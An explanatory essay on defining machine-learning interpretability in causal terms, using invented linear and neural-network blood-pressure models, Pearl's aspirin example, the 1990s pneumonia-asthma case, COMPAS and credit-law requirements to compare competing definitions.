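# Interpretability as human-readable cause and effect, and the case of linear predictors

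## Models, predictions and causes

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers disagree about what that understanding consists of. Some definitions tie it to causes, including Tim Miller's, which Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* favours and under which a model is interpretable to the degree that a human can understand the cause of a decision. The usual example of an interpretable model is the linear predictor, which adds up weighted inputs, while deep neural networks are the usual counterexample. Both are trained by supervised learning.

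### Supervised learning and a linear predictor

Supervised learning starts from a table of past cases. Each row records some input variables, the features x1, ..., xn, and an outcome y. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients in critical care, where age and pre-existing conditions are features and death is the outcome. An analyst chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer searches for the parameter values that bring the function's outputs closest to the recorded outcomes. For a numerical outcome, the usual measure of closeness is the sum of the squared errors. The search yields a function f, and ŷ = f(x) is its prediction for a case with features x. The aim is to predict outcomes that are not yet known. A function with enough parameters can reproduce every past case, so a good fit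 to the table is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. Analysts therefore hold back some rows during the fitting and test the function on those to estimate its accuracy on new cases.

Consider an invented model of systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading, in millimetres of mercury, or mmHg):

predicted blood pressure = 90 + 0.5 × age + 2 × daily grams of salt

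None of its numbers comes from medical data. For a person of 50 who eats 8 grams of salt a day, the prediction is 90 + 25 + 16 = 131. The formula is a linear predictor, a function of the form

f(x) = b + w1x1 + ... + wnxn

where b is the intercept, here 90, and each wj is a weight (statisticians also say coefficient), here 0.5 for age and 2 for salt.

Each weight has units, 0.5 mmHg per year for age and 2 mmHg per gram for salt. If the analyst recorded salt in milligrams, its weight would shrink to 0.002 and every prediction would stay the same, so features cannot be ranked by the size of their weights alone. Formally, the intercept is the prediction for a newborn who eats no salt, though the data need not include such a person. In practice, it sets the level that the other terms raise or lower. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, analysts often use logistic regression, which computes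 the same kind of weighted sum and then passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability between 0 and 1.

### A small neural network

A neural network also computes weighted sums, but it computes several of them, applies a nonlinear step to each, and feeds the results into further weighted sums. An equally invented network for blood pressure might have two intermediate quantities, called hidden units:

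unit A = max(0, 0.1 × age + 0.3 × salt − 6)

unit B = max(0, −0.05 × age + 0.5 × salt − 1)

predicted blood pressure = 120 + 5 × A + 8 × B

The nonlinear step is the "max", which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For the 50-year-old who eats 8 grams of salt, A is 1.4, B is 0.5, and the prediction is 120 + 7 + 4 = 131, as before. Without the "max", the three lines would reduce to a single weighted sum of age and salt, and the network would be a linear predictor. Practical networks have many more units, and the largest have billions of parameters. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

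No single parameter of this network gives the effect of salt on the prediction. Salt enters through the 0.3 in unit A and the 0.5 in unit B, and each number affects the prediction only when its unit is above zero. For the person of 50, a ninth gram raises the prediction by 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5 mmHg. For a person of 70 on the same diet, unit B is at zero and the ninth gram adds only 1.5 mmHg. For a person of 30 who eats 4 grams, both units are at zero and a fifth gram does not change the prediction. A patient reader can work this out with nine parameters, but in a network of many layers, most parameters multiply the outputs of other units, which have no names like "age" or "salt".

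A model is a black box if a person cannot work out its input-output behaviour by inspecting it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box, functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are trade secrets. She puts deep networks in the first group because they apply functions to the outputs of other functions. A secret formula can be quite simple, as in an example from the American courts discussed later.

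### Association, intervention and counterfactual

"Cause" needs the same care as "model". The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates the upper two with aspirin and a headache, and some invented figures extend the example to all three. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people records who had a cold one morning, who took an aspirin, and who had a headache that afternoon.

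| Group | People | With a headache in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, aspirin | 160 | 80 |
| Cold, no aspirin | 40 | 30 |
| No cold, aspirin | 80 | 4 |
| No cold, no aspirin | 720 | 72 |

Association, the lowest level, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. Of the 240 people who took aspirin, 84 (35%) had a headache. Of the 760 who did not, 102 (about 13%) had one. So learning that someone took aspirin should raise our estimate of the probability that they have a headache. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happens to hold.

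People with colds take more aspirin and also have more headaches, so aspirin and headaches can be correlated without aspirin bringing on headaches. A causal diagram makes this explanation exact. It has one point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are cold → aspirin, cold → headache, and aspirin → headache. The cold is a confounder, a common cause that makes aspirin and headache correlate beyond any effect aspirin has on headache.

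Intervention is the second level. It concerns what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, for instance by giving everybody an aspirin whether or not they had a cold. Pearl writes this P(y | do(x)). In the diagram, the intervention deletes the arrow from cold to aspirin, since the cold no longer has any say in who takes the pill, and leaves the other two arrows alone. For a diagram of this shape, with z for the confounder, the answer is

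P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

To calculate the headache rate if everyone took aspirin, we take the rates among aspirin takers with and without colds and average them, weighting each by that group's share of the whole population. This gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. The same calculation with the rates among people who don't take aspirin gives 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23% if nobody took it. The intervention therefore cuts headaches by nine percentage points, even though the association made aspirin look harmful.

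Calculating that answer requires the diagram as well as the table. The calculation relies on the arrows the diagram leaves out, which represent the assumptions that aspirin does not affect who has a cold and that nothing else influences both aspirin and headache. Pearl points out that, for this three-variable diagram, no amount of the same survey data could confirm or refute these assumptions. An experimenter can avoid relying on them by tossing a coin to decide who gets the pill, which physically removes the arrow into aspirin.

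Counterfactual questions, the third level, look back at a particular case. A woman had a cold, took an aspirin and had no headache that afternoon. Would she have had one without the aspirin? Even a perfect experiment can't fully answer this. Among people with colds, half avoid a headache with aspirin and a quarter avoid one without it. Perhaps everyone in that quarter would also have been fine with aspirin, so that the pill prevented a headache in half of those who took it and felt well. Or perhaps aspirin prevents headaches in some people and causes them in others, in which case that share could be higher, up to 100%. The experiment would produce the same percentages either way, because nobody can observe the same woman on the same afternoon both with and without the pill. Narrowing the range requires a further assumption about mechanism. For example, assuming that aspirin never causes headaches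 fixes the share at one half. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that information from one level almost always leaves the levels above it underdetermined.

Supervised learning, as described so far, works at the level of association. Pearl places deep learning there alongside textbook curve-fitting, arguing that both optimise some property of the observed data without referring to anything outside them. The same is true of the linear formula for blood pressure. If an analyst had fitted it to a survey, the weight of 2 would describe how pressure differs between people of the same age who eat different amounts of salt. The analyst would need a causal diagram or an experiment to work out what happens to people who cut down.

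### Medicine, credit and the courts

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that machine learning developed on tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error does little harm. Hospitals, lenders and courts have more at stake in each decision, and someone can demand the reasons for it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known medical case, which dates from the mid-1990s. A research project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5). A less accurate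 but readable system of rules, trained on the same kind of data, contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The association was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A causal diagram would show asthma leading to intensive care, and intensive care to survival. Using the association to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the intensive care that kept them alive.

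The project's members assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew of ways to repair it, but they worried about the patterns they had not found. They rejected the networks and used logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand. The episode is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous error, though it depended on doctors who knew that the rule was absurd. The loss in accuracy from giving up the networks varied, and on the project's other pneumonia dataset it was only about 0.02.

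American law has since given vendors a commercial reason to offer reviewable software. A 2016 statute excluded certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, as the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the maker intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A program that meets all the conditions is not regulated as a device, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The review condition concerns what the clinician can check and does not prescribe any type of model.

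Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, US lenders who turn down an applicant have had to give specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary (CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*) requires those reasons to be factors the lender actually scored. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender must tell her so, even if its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to her. The commentary suggests one way to pick the reasons, which is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. For a system that awards points factor by factor, this takes only subtraction. In 2022 the bureau went further, telling lenders in a circular (CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022)) that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot state accurate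 reasons. The circular was withdrawn in May 2025, according to a legal library's entry on it (NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022)), but the commentary's requirement to disclose the factors scored does not depend on it.

European data protection law makes a similar demand. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision, as CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would satisfy the court.

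Many US courts consult COMPAS, a proprietary tool, on bail and parole. It uses more than 130 factors to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm extracted from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Broward data are similar to those of COMPAS. Longer forms are also more likely to contain clerical mistakes. If staff independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms contain at least one error, and Rudin cites cases in which such errors affected bail and parole decisions.

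COMPAS is a black box because its formula is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could interpret it if its owner published the formula. She doubts the owner will, because a company can charge for access to a secret score but has no obvious way to charge for three short rules.

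## Definitions of interpretability in terms of cause and effect

On the causal definition of interpretability, a model is interpretable to the extent that people can read cause-effect relations from it. Rudin's view that people could interpret COMPAS if its owner published the formula presupposes some standard for what they could then do. On this definition, they could read from the formula, for instance, how much one more prior offence raises a defendant's score. The definition specifies a carrier (the model), a content (cause-effect relations), a form (one that people can read) and a reader (people). The invented formula for blood pressure, 90 + 0.5 × age + 2 × salt, helps to show what each of these adds.

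Interpretability in this sense is a property of the model itself. A hospital could keep a neural network and add a second program that prints reasons for each prediction. Researchers call such explanations post hoc because they come after the model has made its prediction. However good these explanations are, they don't make the network itself any more readable. In the blood-pressure formula, by contrast, the 2 that multiplies salt is part of the calculation.

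The definition requires causal content, meaning a statement of how one quantity would change if someone changed another. "One more gram of salt adds 2 mmHg" meets this requirement, unlike a figure for the model's average error. The definition leaves open whether the effect is the predicted pressure or the patient's actual pressure, and the two can differ.

The definition separates models mostly by whether people can read their cause-effect relations. The small network with two hidden units determines the effect of salt on its prediction as completely as the formula does. So does a network with billions of parameters, since anyone with a computer can change an input and run the network again. If a model only had to contain cause-effect relations between its inputs and its output, every model would meet the definition. The large network is excluded because people cannot read its relations.

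Finally, there is a reader, who must know some arithmetic and what a gram of salt is. The phrase "to the extent" makes interpretability a matter of degree, and the degree can differ between readers.

### From the cause of a decision to cause and effect in a model

The best-known source for the causal view is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. Miller defines interpretability as how far "an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and credits the definition to Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, who surveyed explanation in machine learning in 2017. But *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) reports Biran and Cotton's definition without the word "cause", saying that a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations. If that report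 is accurate, Miller added the causal element.

Miller notes that most theories of causation rest on counterfactuals: one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. His running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. When a user asks why it labelled one picture a spider and not a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. This answer gives one cause that matters for the contrast between spider and beetle. Miller thinks explanations normally work this way, and that nobody needs the complete chain of causes. For example, most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang.

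Understanding the cause of one decision therefore requires less than meeting the causal definition. An applicant may learn from a lender's letter that she was refused a loan because of her car's age. She then knows a cause of that decision without having seen the lender's model, and she knows very little about how the model handles other applications.

Later writers widened Miller's wording. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) quotes the definition as "the causes of a prediction". A course from the Alan Turing Institute extends it to the cause of a model's prediction or behaviour. A Packt textbook section, *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, goes further by including the cause and effect, and the input and output, of a machine learning model, and requires that non-experts in the subject can understand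 them. The glossary entry *Interpretability* from the software company Domino explains cause and effect as knowing which inputs drive the predictions and how the predictions would change if the inputs did. This comes close to the causal definition, with the prediction as the effect.

On the blog of the software company BMC, Johnson ties interpretability to how accurately a model can associate a cause with an effect, and gives examples such as whether loud noise speeds up hearing loss. This ability belongs to the model rather than its reader, and the effect is something in the world. Under this wording, a model that nobody could read might still count as interpretable if it got the causes right. The stronger versions, in which the model itself represents causes and effects, have no known original source. They may have come from successive paraphrases of Miller.

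The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) gives a more technical version of the causal view. It defines a causally interpretable model as one that can explain its decisions through what it would have decided under other circumstances, such as different inputs, components or training settings. A typical question is whether a credit system would have rejected the same applicant had she been of another race. Moraffah and colleagues hold that traditional interpretable models, in which they include linear regression, cannot answer such questions. This seems too strong for changed inputs, since anyone can put a different value into the blood-pressure formula and calculate what it would have predicted. But the formula cannot show what a model trained on different data would have predicted.

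Many definitions of interpretability do not mention causes. For example, the entry on LessWrong, a forum that AI safety researchers use, defines it as the ability of humans or other outside observers to understand a system's decision processes and inner workings.

### Definitions without causes

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from a dictionary definition and defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". It treats causality as a separate property, which a model has if a change it predicts would also occur in the real system. Interpretability is then a way to check for causality. An explanation can be understandable without matching any causal structure, and a reader who sees the mismatch knows there is a problem. The pneumonia rule about asthma fits this account, since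 doctors could reject it only because they understood it.

The weak point of this definition is the word "understandable". Doshi-Velez and Kim offer tests for it instead of a formula. In one, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In another, they also receive the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. The second test measures causal knowledge about the model, so causal knowledge is again part of the evidence for understanding.

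In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo defined interpretability in terms of prediction. As Barbiero and colleagues report the definition, a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The word "efficiently" matters because a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate any network's output by hand. Molnar's *Interpretability* has "consistently" in place of "correctly and efficiently".

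A person can predict a model's decisions without knowing what causes them. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and nearly everyone in one district is poor. An observer who has noticed that the model refuses people from that district can predict most of its decisions there without knowing that they depend on income. She will be wrong when a rich applicant moves in. An observer who could predict the output for every possible input, including altered ones, would not make this mistake. She would also know the effect of every feature on the prediction, since she could compare her forecasts before and after a change. The two definitions therefore differ most when the user has seen only ordinary cases.

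Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define interpretable machine learning as a practice rather than a property of models. The practice is using models to extract from data relevant knowledge about relationships in a domain. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. They ask for both predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. If a simple formula predicts badly, what people learn from it is unlikely to be true of the domain, however easily they can read it.

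Murdoch and colleagues also distinguish interpretable machine learning from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish whether changing one variable will change another. In their view, interpretable machine learning generally describes relationships that are not causal, though it can suggest causes that researchers must then confirm by experiment. Under their definition, a biologist who learns from a model that two genes tend to be active together has interpreted it successfully. But if the causal definition refers to effects in the world, she has not yet learned a cause-effect relation from the model.

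### Inference equivariance

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* gives a mathematical definition of what it means for a user to predict a model. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), informally defined a system as interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. The formal version, called inference equivariance, uses the model's function m, a function h that represents the user's own reasoning, and a translation τ from the model's variables into the user's words.

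The paper's example is a function that takes two numbers about a picture of a digit and returns one number. If we simplify it slightly by allowing only the digits zero and one, its known behaviour is as follows.

| Picture | x1 | x2 | Output of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the user has no idea what the columns stand for. She then adopts a translation: x1 = 1 means "it is a one", x2 = 1 means "it is red", and an output of 1 means "it is even". To test it on the second picture, she can go two ways. She can run the function on (0, 0), get 1, and translate the result into "even". Or she can translate the inputs first, which gives "not a one, not red", and reason for herself that the digit must be a zero and hence even. Both routes end at "even". The model is interpretable to her, through this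 translation, if the routes agree for every possible input:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for all x

A bad translation can make the routes disagree. If the user translated both x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 as "it is a one", she would conclude that every digit is odd, while the function marks the zeros as even. The routes must also agree "for all x", including inputs missing from the table. The table has no red one, so if the function returned 1 for red ones, the user would have passed all three tests while misunderstanding what the function does. Barbiero and colleagues call a function partially interpretable if the routes agree on only some of its inputs.

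Checking every input soon becomes impossible. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible versions. Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. That number is usually estimated at about 10^80, but 10^30 versions are still too many to check. They therefore replace the pixels with a few concepts, such as "red" or "one", chosen so that the pixels carry no further information about the output once the concepts are known. Ten yes-or-no concepts leave only 1,024 combinations to check. Post hoc explanations make the task harder because the user has to check both that a simpler model matches the original and that her own reasoning matches the simpler model.

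The paper presents inference equivariance as also covering Miller's definition. It argues that the concepts and the model's parameters together are the direct causes of the output, so a user whose reasoning agrees with the model on all of them understands how the causes relate to the decision. This is right about inputs, because someone who can predict the output for every input knows how any change to the input would affect the output. But two programs can return the same outputs by different calculations, and a user may reach those outputs in a third way, so agreement on outputs does not guarantee that the user reasons as the model does.

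The group has since conceded the point in *Position* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which holds that the ability to predict a model's outputs is "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. *Position* keeps inference equivariance and adds three conditions. The model should discard information the task does not need, its variables should correspond to units of meaning that people use, and it should have a structure the user can reason with. To illustrate the last condition, the paper compares a student who can think only in linear relations with a researcher who can also handle squares. If the model contains a squared term, only the researcher can understand its behaviour.

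### A lookup table and a law of motion

Two cases test how much these definitions differ. The first is a lookup table that lists a blood-pressure prediction for every age from 20 to 89 and every whole number of grams of salt from 1 to 20. It has 1,400 rows and no formula. The second is the distance a car needs to stop under constant braking, which follows from Newton's laws:

d = v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed when the driver starts to brake and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. If a is 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 6.25 metres, and one travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres.

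Anyone who can find a row can predict the table's output without error. A reader can also find what an eighth gram of salt does to the prediction for a 50-year-old by subtracting the entry for 7 grams from the entry for 8, which satisfies Miller's definition for a single decision. To learn what salt does in general, she would have to make 1,330 such subtractions and look for a pattern in the results. If someone had filled in the table from the linear formula, each subtraction would give 2, which she could have read directly from the formula's weight for salt. The table contains every relation that the formula does, but in a form that people can hardly read. With ten features of twenty values each, it would have about ten trillion rows, too many for a person to survey, although a computer could still find any one of them instantly.

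The braking law, by contrast, has no weight for speed, because the effect of an extra metre per second depends on how fast the car is going. It adds about 1.3 metres of stopping distance at a speed of 10, and 2.6 at a speed of 20. Familiarity can make up for this lack of linearity, because a reader who remembers school algebra sees that doubling the speed quadruples the distance and that doubling the braking rate halves it. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), following Rudin on this point, lists the use of complex but well-known relations, such as Newton's laws, among the factors that affect a predictor's interpretability.

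| Definition | Lookup table of 1,400 rows | Braking law |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the cause of a decision | Passes, by comparing two rows | Passes |
| Reading cause-effect relations from the model | Passes to a small degree | Passes, for readers who know algebra |
| Presentation in understandable terms | Depends on tests with readers | Passes, for readers who know algebra |
| Correct and efficient prediction | Passes | Passes |
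| Extraction of relevant domain knowledge | Fails until someone finds a pattern | Passes if a model learned it from data and it gives its audience insight |
| Inference equivariance alone | Passes | Passes, for users who can calculate it |
| Inference equivariance with the three added conditions | Probably fails, for lack of structure | Passes for the researcher, fails for the student |

The lookup table separates the definitions most clearly. Those that require only correct outputs count it as interpretable, and those that require a general relation in readable form mostly do not. This favours the causal definition, since few people would say they understood a phenomenon because they had a complete table of its values. The braking law is a problem only for someone who equates interpretable models with linear ones, which none of the definitions does. But it shows that a reader cannot tell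 from a formula alone which quantity is the cause. An accident investigator can rearrange the equation to work out a car's speed from its skid marks, and the result is just as readable, although the marks did not cause the speed.

### Objections

Some good explanations do not cite causes. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. One can ask which of Nora's features caused the rejection or were merely correlated with it. Kasirzadeh adds questions about which statistical assumptions and target shaped the model in training, what role the particular training data played, and which features the designers chose to quantify. If staff turnover is expensive, for example, the firm may have defined a good employee as one likely to stay for a long time. Without knowing that, Nora would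 miss much of why she was rejected. Kasirzadeh criticises Miller for dismissing non-causal explanation entirely, but Miller accepts that such explanations exist and places them outside the scope of his survey.

A defender of the causal definition can answer that many of these facts are causes by Miller's counterfactual test. Had the firm chosen another target, Nora might have got the job. Moraffah and colleagues allow for such cases by including changes to training among their alternative circumstances. But this reply does not cover purely mathematical explanations. Suppose that blood pressure fell until middle age and then rose. A linear predictor would get this wrong whatever data the analyst collected, because a straight line cannot fall and then rise. Nobody can intervene on that fact, and someone who grasps it understands the model's errors better than someone who knows only its weights.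 The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that understanding a model consists only in knowing causes. The causal definition can still describe the kind of understanding people need when they want to know what a change would do.

Others doubt that "interpretability" has a single meaning. Zachary Lipton's paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls the concept "both important and slippery" in its subtitle. O'Reilly's *Model Explainability and Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, suggests that the word may be a suitcase word, a single term for several meanings. According to both papers on inference equivariance, Kevin Murphy concluded in a 2023 textbook that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will. The history of the definitions supports this doubt. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* attributes the same criterion, correct and efficient prediction, to Kim,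 to Biran and Cotton, and to Miller in its introduction, but gives each a different definition in an appendix.

*Position* replies that the confusion comes from a lack of formal foundations, and that the properties usually listed, such as sparsity and faithfulness, could follow from its four conditions. At present this is more of a research programme than a result, since Barbiero and colleagues end by calling on others to carry out the derivations. A more modest reply, which needs no unifying theory, is that people can use a word in several senses and still state precisely which one they mean. On this reply, the disagreement over the lookup table is a reason to name the definition whenever someone calls a model interpretable, but it isn't evidence against any particular definition.

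Another difficulty is that interpretability depends on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) argues that describing linear models as intrinsically interpretable is inaccurate and often misleading, because a model that a practitioner reads easily can be almost a black box to a non-expert. Murdoch and colleagues point out that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same model, though all four should be consistent.

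The natural answer is to include the reader in the definition, so that a model is interpretable to a particular person. Miller's "observer" and the user in inference equivariance already work this way. But Barbiero and colleagues observe that every function is in principle interpretable, given a suitable user and translation, so a claim that leaves out the reader has almost no content. Packt's definition, by contrast, includes people who know nothing of the subject, and even the blood-pressure formula might not meet that standard. Anyone who calls linear predictors interpretable therefore has to say for whom, and only experiments can show whether those people read the weights correctly.

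## Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

The causal definition doesn't specify whether an effect is a change in the prediction ŷ or in the outcome y, and the blood-pressure formula looks the same under either reading. Someone who sees "2 mmHg per gram of salt" in it may want to know how the prediction changes when she enters a larger number, and also how her blood pressure changes when she eats more salt.

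### Changing an input and changing the world

Both readings concern an intervention. Suppose someone changes feature xj from a to b and leaves the other features alone. The effect on the prediction is

f(x with xj = b) − f(x with xj = a)

For a linear predictor this is simply wj(b − a). The effect on the outcome uses Pearl's notation for interventions, with E for an average over people:

E[y | do(xj = b)] − E[y | do(xj = a)]

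The second expression does not contain f at all, so nothing in the algebra forces the two to agree.

An input's effect on the prediction is easy to find because the fitted model is the mechanism that produces the prediction. Anyone who can run the model can change one input, keep the rest the same, and compare the results. Confounders cannot interfere because that person chooses every input. Counterfactual questions also have exact answers, since a computer can score the same loan applicant twice, once with her real income and once with a higher one. If the model uses random numbers, both runs must use the same ones.

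The effect on the outcome depends on the world, and the aspirin survey shows how far it can be from the effect on the prediction. Suppose an analyst fits a linear predictor to that survey with aspirin as its only feature (1 for people who took it, 0 for the rest):

predicted probability of a headache = 0.13 + 0.22 × aspirin

Changing the feature from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 22 percentage points. But after adjusting for colds, the calculation shows that giving everyone an aspirin instead of nobody lowers the headache rate by nine points. The formula still summarizes the survey without error.

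### A barometer and a storm

Philosophers of causation often use the example of a barometer, which helps people forecast storms and does not cause them. An invented linear predictor makes the point in numbers:

predicted wind speed tomorrow = 15 + 2.5 × (1013 − barometer reading)

At a reading of 1013 hectopascals, which is about the average at sea level, the predicted wind speed is 15 km/h, a breeze. At 983 hectopascals, it is 90 km/h, which is storm force.

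Many barometers have an adjusting screw. If a visitor turns it until the needle drops from 1013 to 983, the predicted wind speed rises by 75 km/h, but tomorrow's wind doesn't change. In the causal diagram, an approaching low-pressure system has arrows to both the barometer reading and the wind. The reading has an arrow to the prediction but none to the wind. Turning the screw removes the arrow into the reading, just as assigning aspirin by coin toss in an experiment removes the arrow into aspirin.

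The weight on the barometer reading therefore describes exactly how the reading affects ŷ, but not how it affects storms. The predictor could still be accurate for years, provided that nobody touches the screw. Few readers would try to prevent a storm by holding the needle up, because they know how barometers work. If the analyst had labelled the feature x1, the formula would be just as easy to read, but readers could not use that knowledge to avoid the mistake.

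### The pneumonia study

The causal structure was much less obvious in the pneumonia project of the 1990s. The project aimed partly to save money, since treating a pneumonia patient in hospital cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating one at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 features, among them age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

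All eight models picked out low-risk patients about equally well. When a model marked around 30% of the test patients as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5% of that group died.

Every patient in the data, however, had been in hospital. To use the models to decide whom to send home, the researchers had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who built the project's rule-based system, also stated it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). They pointed out that the system had actually learned to predict death among inpatients, so they named its two classes "low risk" and "high risk".

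Neither paper mentions the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. It is known from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, including the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The researchers found the rule one night and asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. After some thought, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern, because hospitals probably admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia at once. Caruana and colleagues later presented this explanation, including the intensive care, as established.

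Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous.

| Patients with pneumonia | Deaths under the usual care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 13% |

The hospital records contain only the middle column. A linear predictor fitted to them would give asthma a weight of −6 percentage points, which is correct for patients who receive the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the difference between the columns, which is 20 points for asthmatics and two for everyone else. If it sent home the patients with the lowest predictions, it would start with the asthmatics, whose risk would rise the most.

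The weight might describe a real effect of asthma, since having asthma could lower a patient's risk as long as hospitals kept giving asthmatics intensive care. But the project's purpose was to change how hospitals treated people, and none of the 46 features in its models recorded what treatment a patient received.

For the same reason, reading the rule could not show why it held. The rule would have been the same under several explanations. One is that asthmatics received intensive care. Another, which Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides, is that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Doctors may also have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home, in which case the asthmatics in the records were less ill to begin with.

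Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem either, because those patients came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics received the same intensive care. Giving asthmatics a low risk therefore improved a model's score, and correcting the weight would probably have made the score slightly worse. The readable rule still had an advantage over the neural network, which had roughly 600 weights and which Cooper and colleagues described as hard to inspect or to modify with medical knowledge.

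But the advantage was smaller than the story suggests, because the rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules, and someone had to notice the odd one. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with an additive model (one that sums a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features), they found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and reported that the original project had not recognised either problem. Readers catch effects that contradict what they already believe, but are likely to miss a wrong effect that looks plausible.

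An expert can change the weight on asthma by hand, but the records do not show what the correct weight is. Caruana's slides note that collecting the right data for asthma would be unethical, because researchers would have to withhold care from people who need it.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) said that the original model is correct for actuarial purposes and good for health insurers, but needs repair before anyone bases treatment decisions on it. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and associations are enough to predict that.

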